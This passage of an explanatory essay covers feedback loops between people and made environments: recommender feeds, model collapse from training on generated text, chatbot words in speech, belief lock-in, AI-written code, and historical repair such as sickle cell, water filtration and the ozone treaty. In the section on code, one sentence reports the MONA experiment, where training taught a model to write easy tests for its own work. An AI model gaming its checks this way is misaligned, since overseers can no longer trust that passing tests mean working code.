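Some evidence suggests that writers adapt. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users whose expressions of moral outrage won approval were more likely to express outrage later. An algorithm that shows outraged posts to more people would presumably bring their writers more approval, although the study measured how people responded to other users, not to the ranking. Stray and colleagues note that something similar happens more slowly in older media, where editors adjust their coverage to raise ratings.

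Users' influence on their friends causes a different error. If a user in the experiment becomes angrier and posts more angry messages, her friends will see them, including any in the comparison group. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured effect shrinks.

Experiments of this kind also mostly leave out retraining. The clicks of a few thousand participants barely affect a model that learns from millions of people, so the experiments cannot show where repeated retraining would lead. For example, if Epstein and colleagues are right about replies, much of the harm comes from the model learning to predict arguments over many rounds of retraining.

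Some of these omitted factors could weaken the effects. Users might tire of angry posts, and writers would then have less reason to produce them. Stray and colleagues expect any feedback loop to level off eventually, since people have limited time and also hear from friends, family and other media. The short-term effects on feelings that Milli and colleagues found may also fade. The effect on society could still be large even if an individual experiment finds small effects, but those small effects are not evidence that it is.

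### What it would take to detect a lasting change

Stray and colleagues sketch a study that would test every link of the loop on one platform, using the same measures. Separate experiments would test whether people's engagement changes what the recommender shows them, whether what it shows them changes what they think, and whether what they think changes what they engage with. They suggest running these experiments for perhaps six months, with enough participants to detect effects that build slowly or occur only in some groups.

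In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) add that researchers need records from every round of the feedback loop, covering what the system recommended, how users reacted and how the company retrained the model on those reactions. Existing data usually include users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and outsiders don't know how often companies retrain.

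A study of lasting preference shift would need a few more things. Put together, it might look like this:

1. Offer users a fixed set of items and record which ones they choose. Also ask which kinds of content they would like to see more or less of.
2. Divide the platform into communities that share few writers or friends. Assign each community to one of two ranking methods at random, and train a separate model for each method.
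3. Run both for at least six months, recording every round of recommendations, reactions and retraining.
4. Give everyone the same feed again, including the same mix of accounts, and wait several months.
5. Repeat the first step with the same items.

If the two groups still choose differently at the end, the difference can't come from what is currently on their screens. It could come from new beliefs or from having discovered unfamiliar subjects, so the researchers would also have to ask people why they made their choices. Asking them about factual claims would help distinguish readers who want something new from those who have been misled about what they are getting.

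Such a study would be expensive. With 20 communities, it would compare ten with ten, so small effects would be hard to detect even if thousands of people lived in each. Liu and colleagues had difficulty recruiting enough people for sessions of less than half an hour. Only the platform could train separate models and restore everyone's feeds, so outside researchers would need its cooperation.

Stray and colleagues also raise an ethical concern, suggesting that researchers studying extremism should perhaps only make feeds less extreme than they already are. That would protect participants, but it would test only whether existing tastes fade when the feed improves. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only when they switched an algorithm on, so researchers who only make feeds less extreme could miss the change they are looking for.

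## What happens when models learn from text they have shaped?

Experiments on feeds mostly leave out retraining, but researchers can study it directly with language models. These programs learn to predict the next word in a text, mostly from public web pages, and they now write some of those pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models. They ran two AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

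That estimate covers all pages, old and new. For new pages, Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be right, because the overall share will keep rising as long as new pages have a higher machine-written share than old ones.

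The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked ones, and about 6% on US government and university domains. It includes pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, so it overstates how much of the web has no human source.

### How rare cases disappear

The simplest version of the loop works like this:

1. Engineers train a model on a set of texts.
2. The model generates new texts at random, in roughly the proportions it has learned.
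3. Engineers train the next model on the generated texts alone.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a cookbook has 100 recipes, including three for soup and one for a regional dumpling. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new recipes. The chance that none of them is for the dumpling is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained only on the new recipes, can't learn the dumpling, so it never comes back. The chance that the dumpling has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and 62% after three. For soup, the chances after one, two and three rounds are 5%, 15% and 24%.

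The dumpling could also be lucky and get two or three recipes in the next round. But a dish that falls to zero recipes can't come back, so dishes keep dropping out until all 100 recipes are for the same one. The dumpling has a 1% chance of being that dish.

A larger dataset slows the process, but it doesn't protect the rarest items. An item that appears once in a million texts still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million.

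Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of this process, which they call *model collapse*, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. Sampling error is the main cause, but a model can also be too simple to represent the data, or training may fail to find the best fit. These other errors can add things that were never in the original data.

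They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. The model read each passage and wrote a continuation, and the next model trained on these continuations. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles had reduced the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

When later models were trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose at first and then levelled off. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

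This damage is real but much milder than complete collapse. The proof that collapse must eventually be complete assumes an endless series of models, each learning only from the one before it.

### Why it matters whether new data replace the old

Training a new model doesn't remove older text from the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether it matters if generated data replaces the old data in each round of training or is added to it. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of simple children's stories. The models got worse at predicting real stories from round to round when generated data replaced the old data, but stayed as good or got better when it was added.

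Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers gave later models equally large training sets of purely generated stories, performance still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the first dataset helps, but it doesn't show that the dataset has to be human-written.

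Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If *C* is the first model's error, the error after *n* rounds is:

- *C* × *n*, if each round's data replace the last
- *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), if the data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. As a multiple of the first model's error, the results are:

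| Rounds | Data replaced | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Each round adds random error. When each batch is added to the earlier data, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total, so it shifts the model by only 1/*n* as much and adds only 1/*n*² as much squared error. By round 100, the original data make up 1% of the total, but the error has barely grown. In the cookbook example, an unlucky round would leave one recipe in 200 for the dumpling instead of none, so a later model could still learn it.

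However, rare details can disappear even when average error stays low. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. When generated pictures replaced the earlier training data, the output converged on a single face. When they were added to the earlier data instead, error rose slowly and the faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

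### What researchers still disagree about

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

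Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error will not grow out of control, since real data will remain available and developers are getting better at filtering. They expect models to lose some rare data, but they can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer and one co-author also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is not an independent assessment of those experiments.

They also point out that in the simplest theory, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With a dataset the size of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse, but much less so about the dumpling.

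*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result known as *strong model collapse*, in which even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result and the accumulation theorem can both hold because they use different comparisons. A model's error can stay bounded, as in the theorem, and still be higher than it would have been with the same amount of purely human data.

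Filtering out machine-written text might help, but it has drawbacks. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) presents a method for detecting synthetic text in a training set. In a small test, contamination did not reduce accuracy, so filtering had no loss to repair, and it risked doing harm by removing text that wasn't synthetic.

Most of this theory also describes a single chain of models, each learning from the last. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that thousands of real models draw on shared data and contaminate each other's training sets. The single-chain results may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the web as a whole would change.

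### Chatbot words in human speech

Human text is a less useful check on models if its writers have picked up habits from models. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for such habits in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, whose data now run to April 2026. They chose speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them.

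The researchers first asked GPT models to edit texts that people had written, and scored each word by how much more common it became. "Delve" was at or near the top. They then transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted. For each word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour but that had followed a similar trend in use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

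In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the evidence was strong for only 13.

Use of "delve" later fell below the expected level. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models had also stopped overusing it. Use of less notorious words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained elevated.

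The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

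Together, the two studies are good evidence that people pick up words from chatbots. But the experiment consisted of a single short session, and the podcasts include only English speakers who chose to speak in public. ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words.

Yakura and colleagues measured the words people choose and left open whether ideas spread in the same way. Their conclusion that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training models therefore goes further than their evidence. Someone who says "meticulous" more often can still report a flood that is missing from every model's training data.

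### Could shared beliefs lock in?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that beliefs could also circulate between models and people. They define *lock-in* as one set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, even though it already includes the estimates they gave the AI earlier, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

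Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Each time an old measurement travels from the people to the AI and back, its total weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the weight shrinks with each round trip and everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the first few noisy measurements determine the final estimate, which is almost certainly wrong.

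With 100 people, the loop crosses this threshold if both weights are just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but they acknowledge that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also assumes that people never learn to discount opinions that the loop repeats back to them.

In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people with differing views on a controversial question from Reddit, an online forum. It also played an authority that summarised their views and reported back to them. The group converged near one extreme on all four questions tested. However, the same model played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence came in from outside.

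The real conversations came from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They counted diversity as low when two concepts picked at random tended to be close. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

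They also checked whether the trend changed when a new version of a model replaced an old one. For the same group of concepts, diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. Among the most active users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped and something else could have changed at the same time. A new version may also be better at different tasks, which would change what people ask about even if it had learned nothing from its users. The measure tracks the topics people raise, so it can't show whether they came to agree or whether any shared belief was false.

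### Code that models write and then work in

Software is another environment that language models increasingly build for themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

When a later version of Claude works on this codebase, it has to read and extend what earlier versions wrote. The code is therefore an ecological inheritance, like the beaver's pond. If earlier versions favoured a certain way of organising programs, later ones may follow it to keep the code consistent. This could happen even if Anthropic never trained a model on the code.

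The 80% figure comes from Anthropic itself. It shows how exposed the company is to such a loop, but it isn't evidence that the loop has done any harm. Code also has an outside check that most web text lacks, because a program can crash or give the wrong answer. That check is weaker if a model also writes the tests. In the MONA experiment, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests.

### What has to come from outside the loop

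*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other and from other sources. In a wide range of cases, a model collapses if its data can be traced back, through any number of other models, to a model with no stable source. A model can train entirely on generated text and avoid collapse, as long as the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources.

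The outcome therefore depends largely on whether developers keep material from outside the loop, such as archives from before chatbots, new reporting and measurements, and the results of running a program. Keeping it in the dataset may not be enough, since the people in the lock-in model received new measurements at every step and still settled on the wrong answer. The outside material also has to carry enough weight to change what the AI model learns, and someone may have to ensure this for rare cases. Old archives alone aren't sufficient, because they don't cover what has happened since.

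## When have societies repaired harm from environments they made?

People have lived in surroundings they made for thousands of years, and Laland and Brown argue from this record that human behaviour usually keeps up with the changes people cause. Chatbots have been changing the web for only a few years, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will repair the damage.

### Why Laland and Brown expect repair

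Some evolutionary psychologists claim that human minds evolved for hunting and gathering in small groups in Africa, so people in modern cities should have an unusually large adaptive lag. In response, Laland and Brown accept that every species has some lag, but they suspect that humans have less of it than other primates.

People mostly build things that suit them. A cup works well for an animal with skilful hands that easily reach its mouth, but is of little use to most others. Makers keep the designs that people find useful and drop the rest. A city looks very different from the African savanna, but if its kitchens and heating meet the same bodily needs that people had there, many selection pressures in the two places may be similar.

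Laland and Brown argue that even destructive activity can immediately benefit the people who change the environment and those who buy from them. In their example, the number of golden lion tamarins, a kind of monkey, may fall while logging companies get rich and their customers enjoy wooden houses. Laland and Brown accept that other species can suffer badly and that the damage may eventually reduce human fitness too.

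When people create a problem for themselves, they can respond with more cultural change. Farmers have met food shortages with new methods and water shortages with irrigation. Reading and other close work made some children short-sighted because of genes that had caused no trouble before, and glasses removed most of the disadvantage without changing the genes.

When a society does not repair the harm through cultural change, its population evolves in response. The society may have no remedy, the remedy may cost too much, or people may not realise that they are causing the harm. Laland and Brown cite a review of 63 studies of natural selection in 62 species. At the median strength of selection in those studies, a trait would change by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans. This is fast for evolution, but too slow to solve a problem within the lifetime of anyone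 who suffers from it.

Laland and Brown argue that if people were badly suited to their new surroundings, their numbers should have fallen as those surroundings became less like the ones their ancestors lived in. Instead, human numbers exploded, and only after the end of the Pleistocene, about 12,000 years ago, as people took up farming and later developed modern technology and medicine. Even in countries where birth rates have dropped, populations are fairly stable.

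They also list exceptions, such as religious celibacy and destructive drug use. Harmful practices can spread because people copy others to save the effort of working out which practices are useful, and sometimes copy a bad one.

### What genetic repair cost the yam farmers

Laland and Brown's main example of repair through genes is the yam farmers of West Africa, whose clearings spread malaria. Kwa-speaking farmers have been clearing forest there for at least several thousand years (O'Brien and Laland, *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture*, 2012). Mosquitoes thrive in the clearings because they breed best in sunlit pools.

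The sickle-cell variant alters haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. In people with one copy, some red cells become stiff and sickle-shaped, and the spleen removes them along with any parasites inside. The variant did not become as common among neighbouring Kwa speakers who farm differently. This comparison is the main evidence that the clearings made the variant more common, although the neighbours may have differed in other ways.

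The sickle cell variant probably predates the expansion of farming in Africa. *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* cites two estimates of when it first appeared, about 7,300 and about 22,000 years ago. *Current modalities of sickle cell disease management* dates its spread through Africa to around 3,000 years ago, as farming expanded. If these dates are right, a few people already had the variant when malaria made it useful. A population without it would have had to wait for a helpful mutation to arise by chance.

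A simple model can show how many deaths this kind of repair involves. *Sickle Cell Disease in Children and Adolescents* reports that one person in five has a single copy of the variant in badly affected countries such as Nigeria. Suppose that in a village with a similar share of carriers, malaria kills one in nine of the children who have no copy, one copy gives complete protection, and children with two copies always die of sickle-cell disease before they can have children of their own. For every 1,000 births, the results are:

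| Copies of the variant | Children born | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 90 from malaria |
| One | 180 | 0 |
| Two | 10 | 10 from sickle-cell disease |

In total, 100 children die. Without the variant, malaria would have killed one in nine of all 1,000, or about 111, so the variant has prevented only about 11 deaths. It also can't become more common. The 900 survivors have 1,800 copies of the gene, of which 180 are the sickle variant. That is one in ten, the same as at birth, so the next generation will suffer the same losses.

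The village is invented, and real protection is less complete, but the same trade-off applies wherever one copy of a gene protects people and two copies cause a serious disease. The population becomes better protected, but some children who inherit two copies die.

Parents noticed the deaths. According to *Sickle Cell Disease*, West Africans had names for the disease before the twentieth century, and some of these names refer to children destined to die and be reborn as their own siblings. But to connect the deaths with the clearings, parents would have had to know how mosquitoes spread malaria and how children inherit the variant.

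O'Brien and Laland suggest that the farmers may have found a partial remedy in yams, which contain compounds that might ease the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Because farmers were unlikely to have chosen such a crop by chance, O'Brien and Laland suspect that they first planted something else and switched to yams after discovering the benefit. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the farmers were treating a side effect of the genetic repair while the malaria continued.

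The side effect can also outlast the malaria. About three centuries ago, Dutch settlers brought enslaved West Africans to Curaçao, an island free of malaria, and to the swampy mainland nearby, where malaria was common. By the mid-1960s, O'Brien and Laland report, the variant's frequency was 18.5% on the mainland and 6.5% on the island. It had become rarer on Curaçao because it no longer protected anyone there and children with two copies continued to die, but it had not disappeared.

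### How much did clean water do for cities?

Urban sanitation is a better test of cultural repair because researchers can compare death rates before and after a city acted. In the mid-1800s, death rates in US and Western European cities were much higher than in the countryside. By the 1940s, this difference had almost vanished, according to *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, in which the economists D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees summarise their research for the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

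In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller published the best-known estimate of how much clean water contributed to the decline in mortality. They studied 13 US cities between 1900 and 1936. The cities began filtering their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could check whether deaths fell after each change. They concluded that filtration explained 43% of the decline in total mortality.

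Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found a much smaller effect. Like Cutler and Miller, they found that water filtration greatly reduced typhoid deaths. Filtration also reduced infant mortality by 11–12%, far too little to explain the whole decline. They found no evidence that sewage treatment, chlorination or clean-milk rules had contributed.

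They also checked the earlier data. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, they report that 79 of the 410 infant death figures were copied incorrectly, and that correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds. Using consistent population figures halved the estimated effect on total mortality.

A death rate is deaths divided by population, so it depends on which population figure researchers use. Suppose 9,000 people die each year in a city, and one source lists 500,000 residents. The death rate is 18 per 1,000. If researchers switch sources in the year a filtration plant opens, and the new source lists 525,000 residents, the rate drops to 17.1 even though health hasn't improved. Researchers also have to decide how to count the year a plant opened, since residents may have had filtered water for only a few months of it.

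Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, acknowledged clear mistakes in their data and a smaller effect on infants than they had thought. But correcting the mistakes lowered their estimate for total mortality only from 43% to 38%. They attributed much of the remaining disagreement to population figures and the treatment of partial years, and noted that ideal population data are hard to find. Anderson and colleagues published a reply in the same issue. The evidence that filtration prevented typhoid is strong, but how much filtration contributed to the overall decline in mortality is still uncertain.

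Anderson and colleagues suggest that if clean water did not cause most of the decline, better nutrition and living conditions may have, but they call this "an educated guess". Their work on tuberculosis similarly found that the campaign against the disease explained very little of the fall in deaths, from 194 per 100,000 Americans in 1900 to 71 in 1930. During those years, campaigners got cities to ban spitting in public, and states opened sanatoriums, where patients lived apart from other people. A state sanatorium reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4%.

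In Laland and Brown's account, people notice a problem and respond to it. A fall in deaths counts as correction whatever caused it, but if city dwellers survived mainly because they could afford more food, much of the repair was a by-product of economic growth, and nobody can rely on growth to fix the next problem.

The dispute, however, covers only the twentieth century. Urban mortality had been falling for decades before 1900, and cities had built large sewer systems in the nineteenth century. NBER notes that Anderson and colleagues plan to study this earlier period next, and they may find that deliberate sanitation did more to reduce mortality than their twentieth-century results suggest.

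Filtration plants were often very expensive for city governments, and some of the people who most needed clean water had little political power. The historian Werner Troesken noticed that Black and white residents of US cities lived almost side by side around 1900. He argued that Black families got clean water partly because this made it costly to leave them out of the water system, and partly because officials feared that disease would spread from Black residents to white ones.

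A study of 1906–1938 by Anderson and colleagues fits this account. Chlorinating water, which was fairly cheap, reduced infant mortality by 9% among Black families but had no visible effect among white ones. Black families may have been less able to boil their water before chlorination, or their children may have been less well nourished and so more vulnerable to infection. An improvement like this is easy to miss in citywide figures because most of the infants counted did not benefit.

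### How governments acted on the ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the twentieth century, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals into refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. These chemicals drifted upwards and destroyed ozone, especially over Antarctica. Scientists first described the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026).

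Governments acted unusually quickly. In 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone loss as a global problem, and on 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which led them to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Every country has now ratified the protocol. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of these chemicals above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000.

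The ozone layer itself will take much longer to recover, because the old chemicals break down slowly. According to the official scientific assessment from 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2045 over the Arctic, 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic date is 79 years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

More recent reports are slightly less optimistic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s as the expected recovery date for the Antarctic hole. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research finding that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products could delay global recovery by up to a decade. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

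The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between early September and mid-October 2026, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026).

An unusually strong ring of winds around the pole made the 2026 hole larger by prolonging the loss of ozone. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been another 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak levels. Someone who compared only the sizes of the two holes could have concluded that the treaty had nearly succeeded in 2025 and was failing a year later.

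### Who noticed, who could act and who suffered

The three cases differ in who knew about the harm and who had the means to stop it:

| | Malaria among yam farmers | Disease in US cities | Ozone loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the harm lasted | Thousands of years, and it continues | From the mid-1800s or earlier until the 1940s | From around 1980 until the 2060s or 2070s |
| Who noticed | Parents, but they could not have known the cause | Health officials and campaigners | Atmospheric scientists |
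| Who could act | Farmers, by giving up land that fed them | City governments | National governments, acting together |
| Whether those people suffered the harm | Yes | Partly, since infections could spread between neighbours | Yes, but later generations gain much of the benefit |

The yam farmers had the strongest reason to act, since their children were dying. They could not repair the harm because they didn't know what caused it and needed the clearings for food. Suffering harm may make people more willing to act, as Troesken's account of US cities suggests, but it doesn't give them knowledge of the cause or a practical alternative. Governments had both by the time they agreed to replace CFCs.

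Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the speed of repair depends heavily on measurement. Nobody can see or feel a thinning ozone layer, and without instruments people might have learned of it only from rising rates of skin cancer.

### What population growth and survival can prove

Population growth is good evidence of fitness, but much weaker evidence that people repair the harm they cause. In the invented village, one child in ten dies, but if each woman has five children, four or five will usually survive and the population will more than double in a generation. O'Brien and Laland themselves note that early farming often brought hard work and ill health, yet farming populations were the ones that grew.

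Population growth is also a net result, so if better harvests save more lives than malaria takes, the population will rise even if nobody does anything about the malaria. Nobody could have detected the ozone problem from population figures either, since the world's population kept growing while the hole got worse. Laland and Brown add that growth itself is a fundamental cause of overexploitation, so growth that looks like success today may lead to harm later.

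Laland and Brown say that if townspeople had lacked the technology to deal with disease, either the adaptive lag would have persisted, genes would have evolved, or the population would have crashed. Societies that crash leave fewer descendants and fewer records, so the historical record probably also overrepresents societies that repaired the harm.

Studying only the societies that survived can make repair look more common than it was. Suppose 100 ancient towns pollute their water. Of these, 40 repair the damage, 45 die out, and 15 survive with bad water. A historian who studies the 55 surviving towns will find that 40 of them, or 73%, solved the problem, although the true figure is 40%. If the pollution had been too mild to destroy any town, she would have found the right figure. Evidence from survivors is therefore least reliable for the deadliest harms. Archaeologists can reduce the bias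 by studying abandoned towns, but ruins don't always show why people left.

This objection doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. No major US city disappeared between 1900 and 1940, so it doesn't affect the dispute over filtration. Malaria in West Africa is a failure we can still see because the farming societies survived it. The ozone treaty succeeded, but there is only one atmosphere, so the treaty can't show how often such efforts succeed.

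The choice of examples can create a similar bias even when every society survives. Drains, irrigation, vaccines and glasses are all remedies that people eventually found, and Laland and Brown do not count the problems that still have no remedy. Laland and colleagues list climate change and deforestation among the problems that human niche construction now causes. Some of these may get worse because each change makes the next more likely, or because the people who profit from them can prevent repair.

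## When do made environments run away or trap their makers?

Repair can take generations even after people agree on it, because an altered environment goes on affecting people after they stop altering it. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman) studied this delay in a model with two genetic traits. One trait changes a resource in the environment, and the amount of that resource determines how useful the other trait is. A population like this can show *inertia*, which means it doesn't respond noticeably to selection for several generations, and *momentum*, which means it keeps evolving in the same direction after the selection has stopped or reversed (Laland and O'Brien, 2010, *Niche Construction Theory and Archaeology*).

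### Why change starts late and stops late

In an invented village, farmers clear forest, and water collects in the clearings. Let *R* be the amount of standing water, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* the share of villagers who clear land. The forest grows back slowly, so 90% of the water remains from one generation to the next:

*R* (now) = 0.9 × *R* (one generation ago) + 0.07 × *p* + 0.03

Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2011), in *Runaway cultural niche construction*, use a rule of this form. If nobody clears land, the water settles at 0.3, and if everyone does, it rises towards 1. Suppose a costly trait that protects against malaria spreads only when *R* is above 0.5. Everyone starts clearing at once, and everyone stops after 20 generations:

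| Generations since clearing began | Standing water | Protective trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Declines |
| 3 | 0.49 | Declines |
| 4 | 0.54 | Spreads |
| 20 (clearing stops) | 0.91 | Spreads |
| 30 | 0.51 | Spreads |
| 31 | 0.49 | Declines |

The trait doesn't start to spread until the fourth generation, a delay called inertia. It then keeps spreading for ten generations (about 200 years) after the last farmer stops clearing, which is called momentum. Both delays depend on how long the water lasts. Rendell and colleagues assume that only 70% of the resource remains each generation, with 0.2 for the practice and 0.1 for natural renewal. With those figures, the trait would start to spread after one generation and stop about three generations after the clearing ended.

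Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, model a resource in which each generation's contribution fades by a constant factor. If 90% of a contribution survives each generation and people always behave the same way, the living generation is responsible for only a tenth of the total effect. If that generation stops doing damage, it removes only a tenth of the total at first. If half of a contribution survives each generation, it removes half. The ozone layer has the same kind of lag.

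Momentum delays repair but doesn't prevent it, since the village eventually dries out. The outlook is worse if the altered environment also makes people more likely to keep altering it.

### How a costly practice can spread by changing its surroundings

Rendell and colleagues simulated 3,600 people on a grid of 60 by 60 squares. Some follow a cultural practice that increases a local resource, and the resource makes a gene variant called A more useful. People have children with a neighbour, and the children settle nearby. The practice can then spread as follows:

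1. By chance, several people who follow the practice live close together, and the resource builds up around them.
2. A becomes more common there, because that is where it is useful.
3. People find partners nearby, so the practice and A increasingly occur in the same people.
4. Selection favours A, and the practice spreads along with it.

Biologists call the last step *hitchhiking*. Suppose that at the edge of such a cluster, where the resource is plentiful for everyone, 100 people out of some larger number born would normally survive. Having A adds 10 survivors, and following the practice subtracts 5. If half of those who follow the practice have A, and so do half of those who don't, the followers average 100 survivors (100 − 5 + 5) and the others average 105. But if 80% of followers and only 20% of the others have A, the followers average 103 and the others 102. The practice then becomes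 more common, although it harms everyone who follows it.

In the simulation, the practice often spread to everyone when it reduced fitness only slightly, and sometimes when it reduced fitness by 5%. It reached higher frequencies when people mated locally than when they could mate and settle anywhere, because the practice and A don't stay together in a mixed population. However, local mating made little difference if the practice reduced fitness by 10%, or if the children of mixed couples tended not to learn it. The effect also broke down when people had more than an 80% chance of learning from someone other than a parent, which is a serious limit because people in modern societies learn a great deal from strangers.

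Variant A usually spread to the whole population even if it reduced fitness by more than 5%. If children of mixed couples were slightly more likely than not to learn the practice, A could spread even if it reduced fitness by more than 10%, with or without local mating. In some runs, changing the starting share of the practice or of A by a tenth changed the result from probable extinction to near-certain success. Chance events in a small founding population could therefore have very long-lasting effects.

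Rendell and colleagues compare this process to the evolution of extravagant ornaments such as the peacock's tail. The geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed that females who prefer such an ornament have offspring who inherit both the preference and the ornament, so each helps the other spread. In both cases, a trait that makes survival harder can still spread because of the traits it occurs with.

The simulation by Rendell and colleagues shows that runaway niche construction is possible, but it does not show that it is common. They concentrated on parameter values for which the effect could occur, and they warn that it disappears for others.

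Some runaway processes don't need genes. *The Anthropocene condition* describes hunters who deplete the animals they prefer. Methods for catching a wider range of species then become more valuable, and the hunters who adopt them deplete more species, which makes the methods more useful still.

### How everyone can get stuck with a harmful practice

A runaway process must stop once everyone follows the practice, but the practice may persist. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* (Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman, 2012) gives an example with two cultural traits. The first always lowers fitness, by 20% in people who also have the second and by 60% in those who don't. The population ends up with everyone having both traits or nobody having either, depending on the starting mix.

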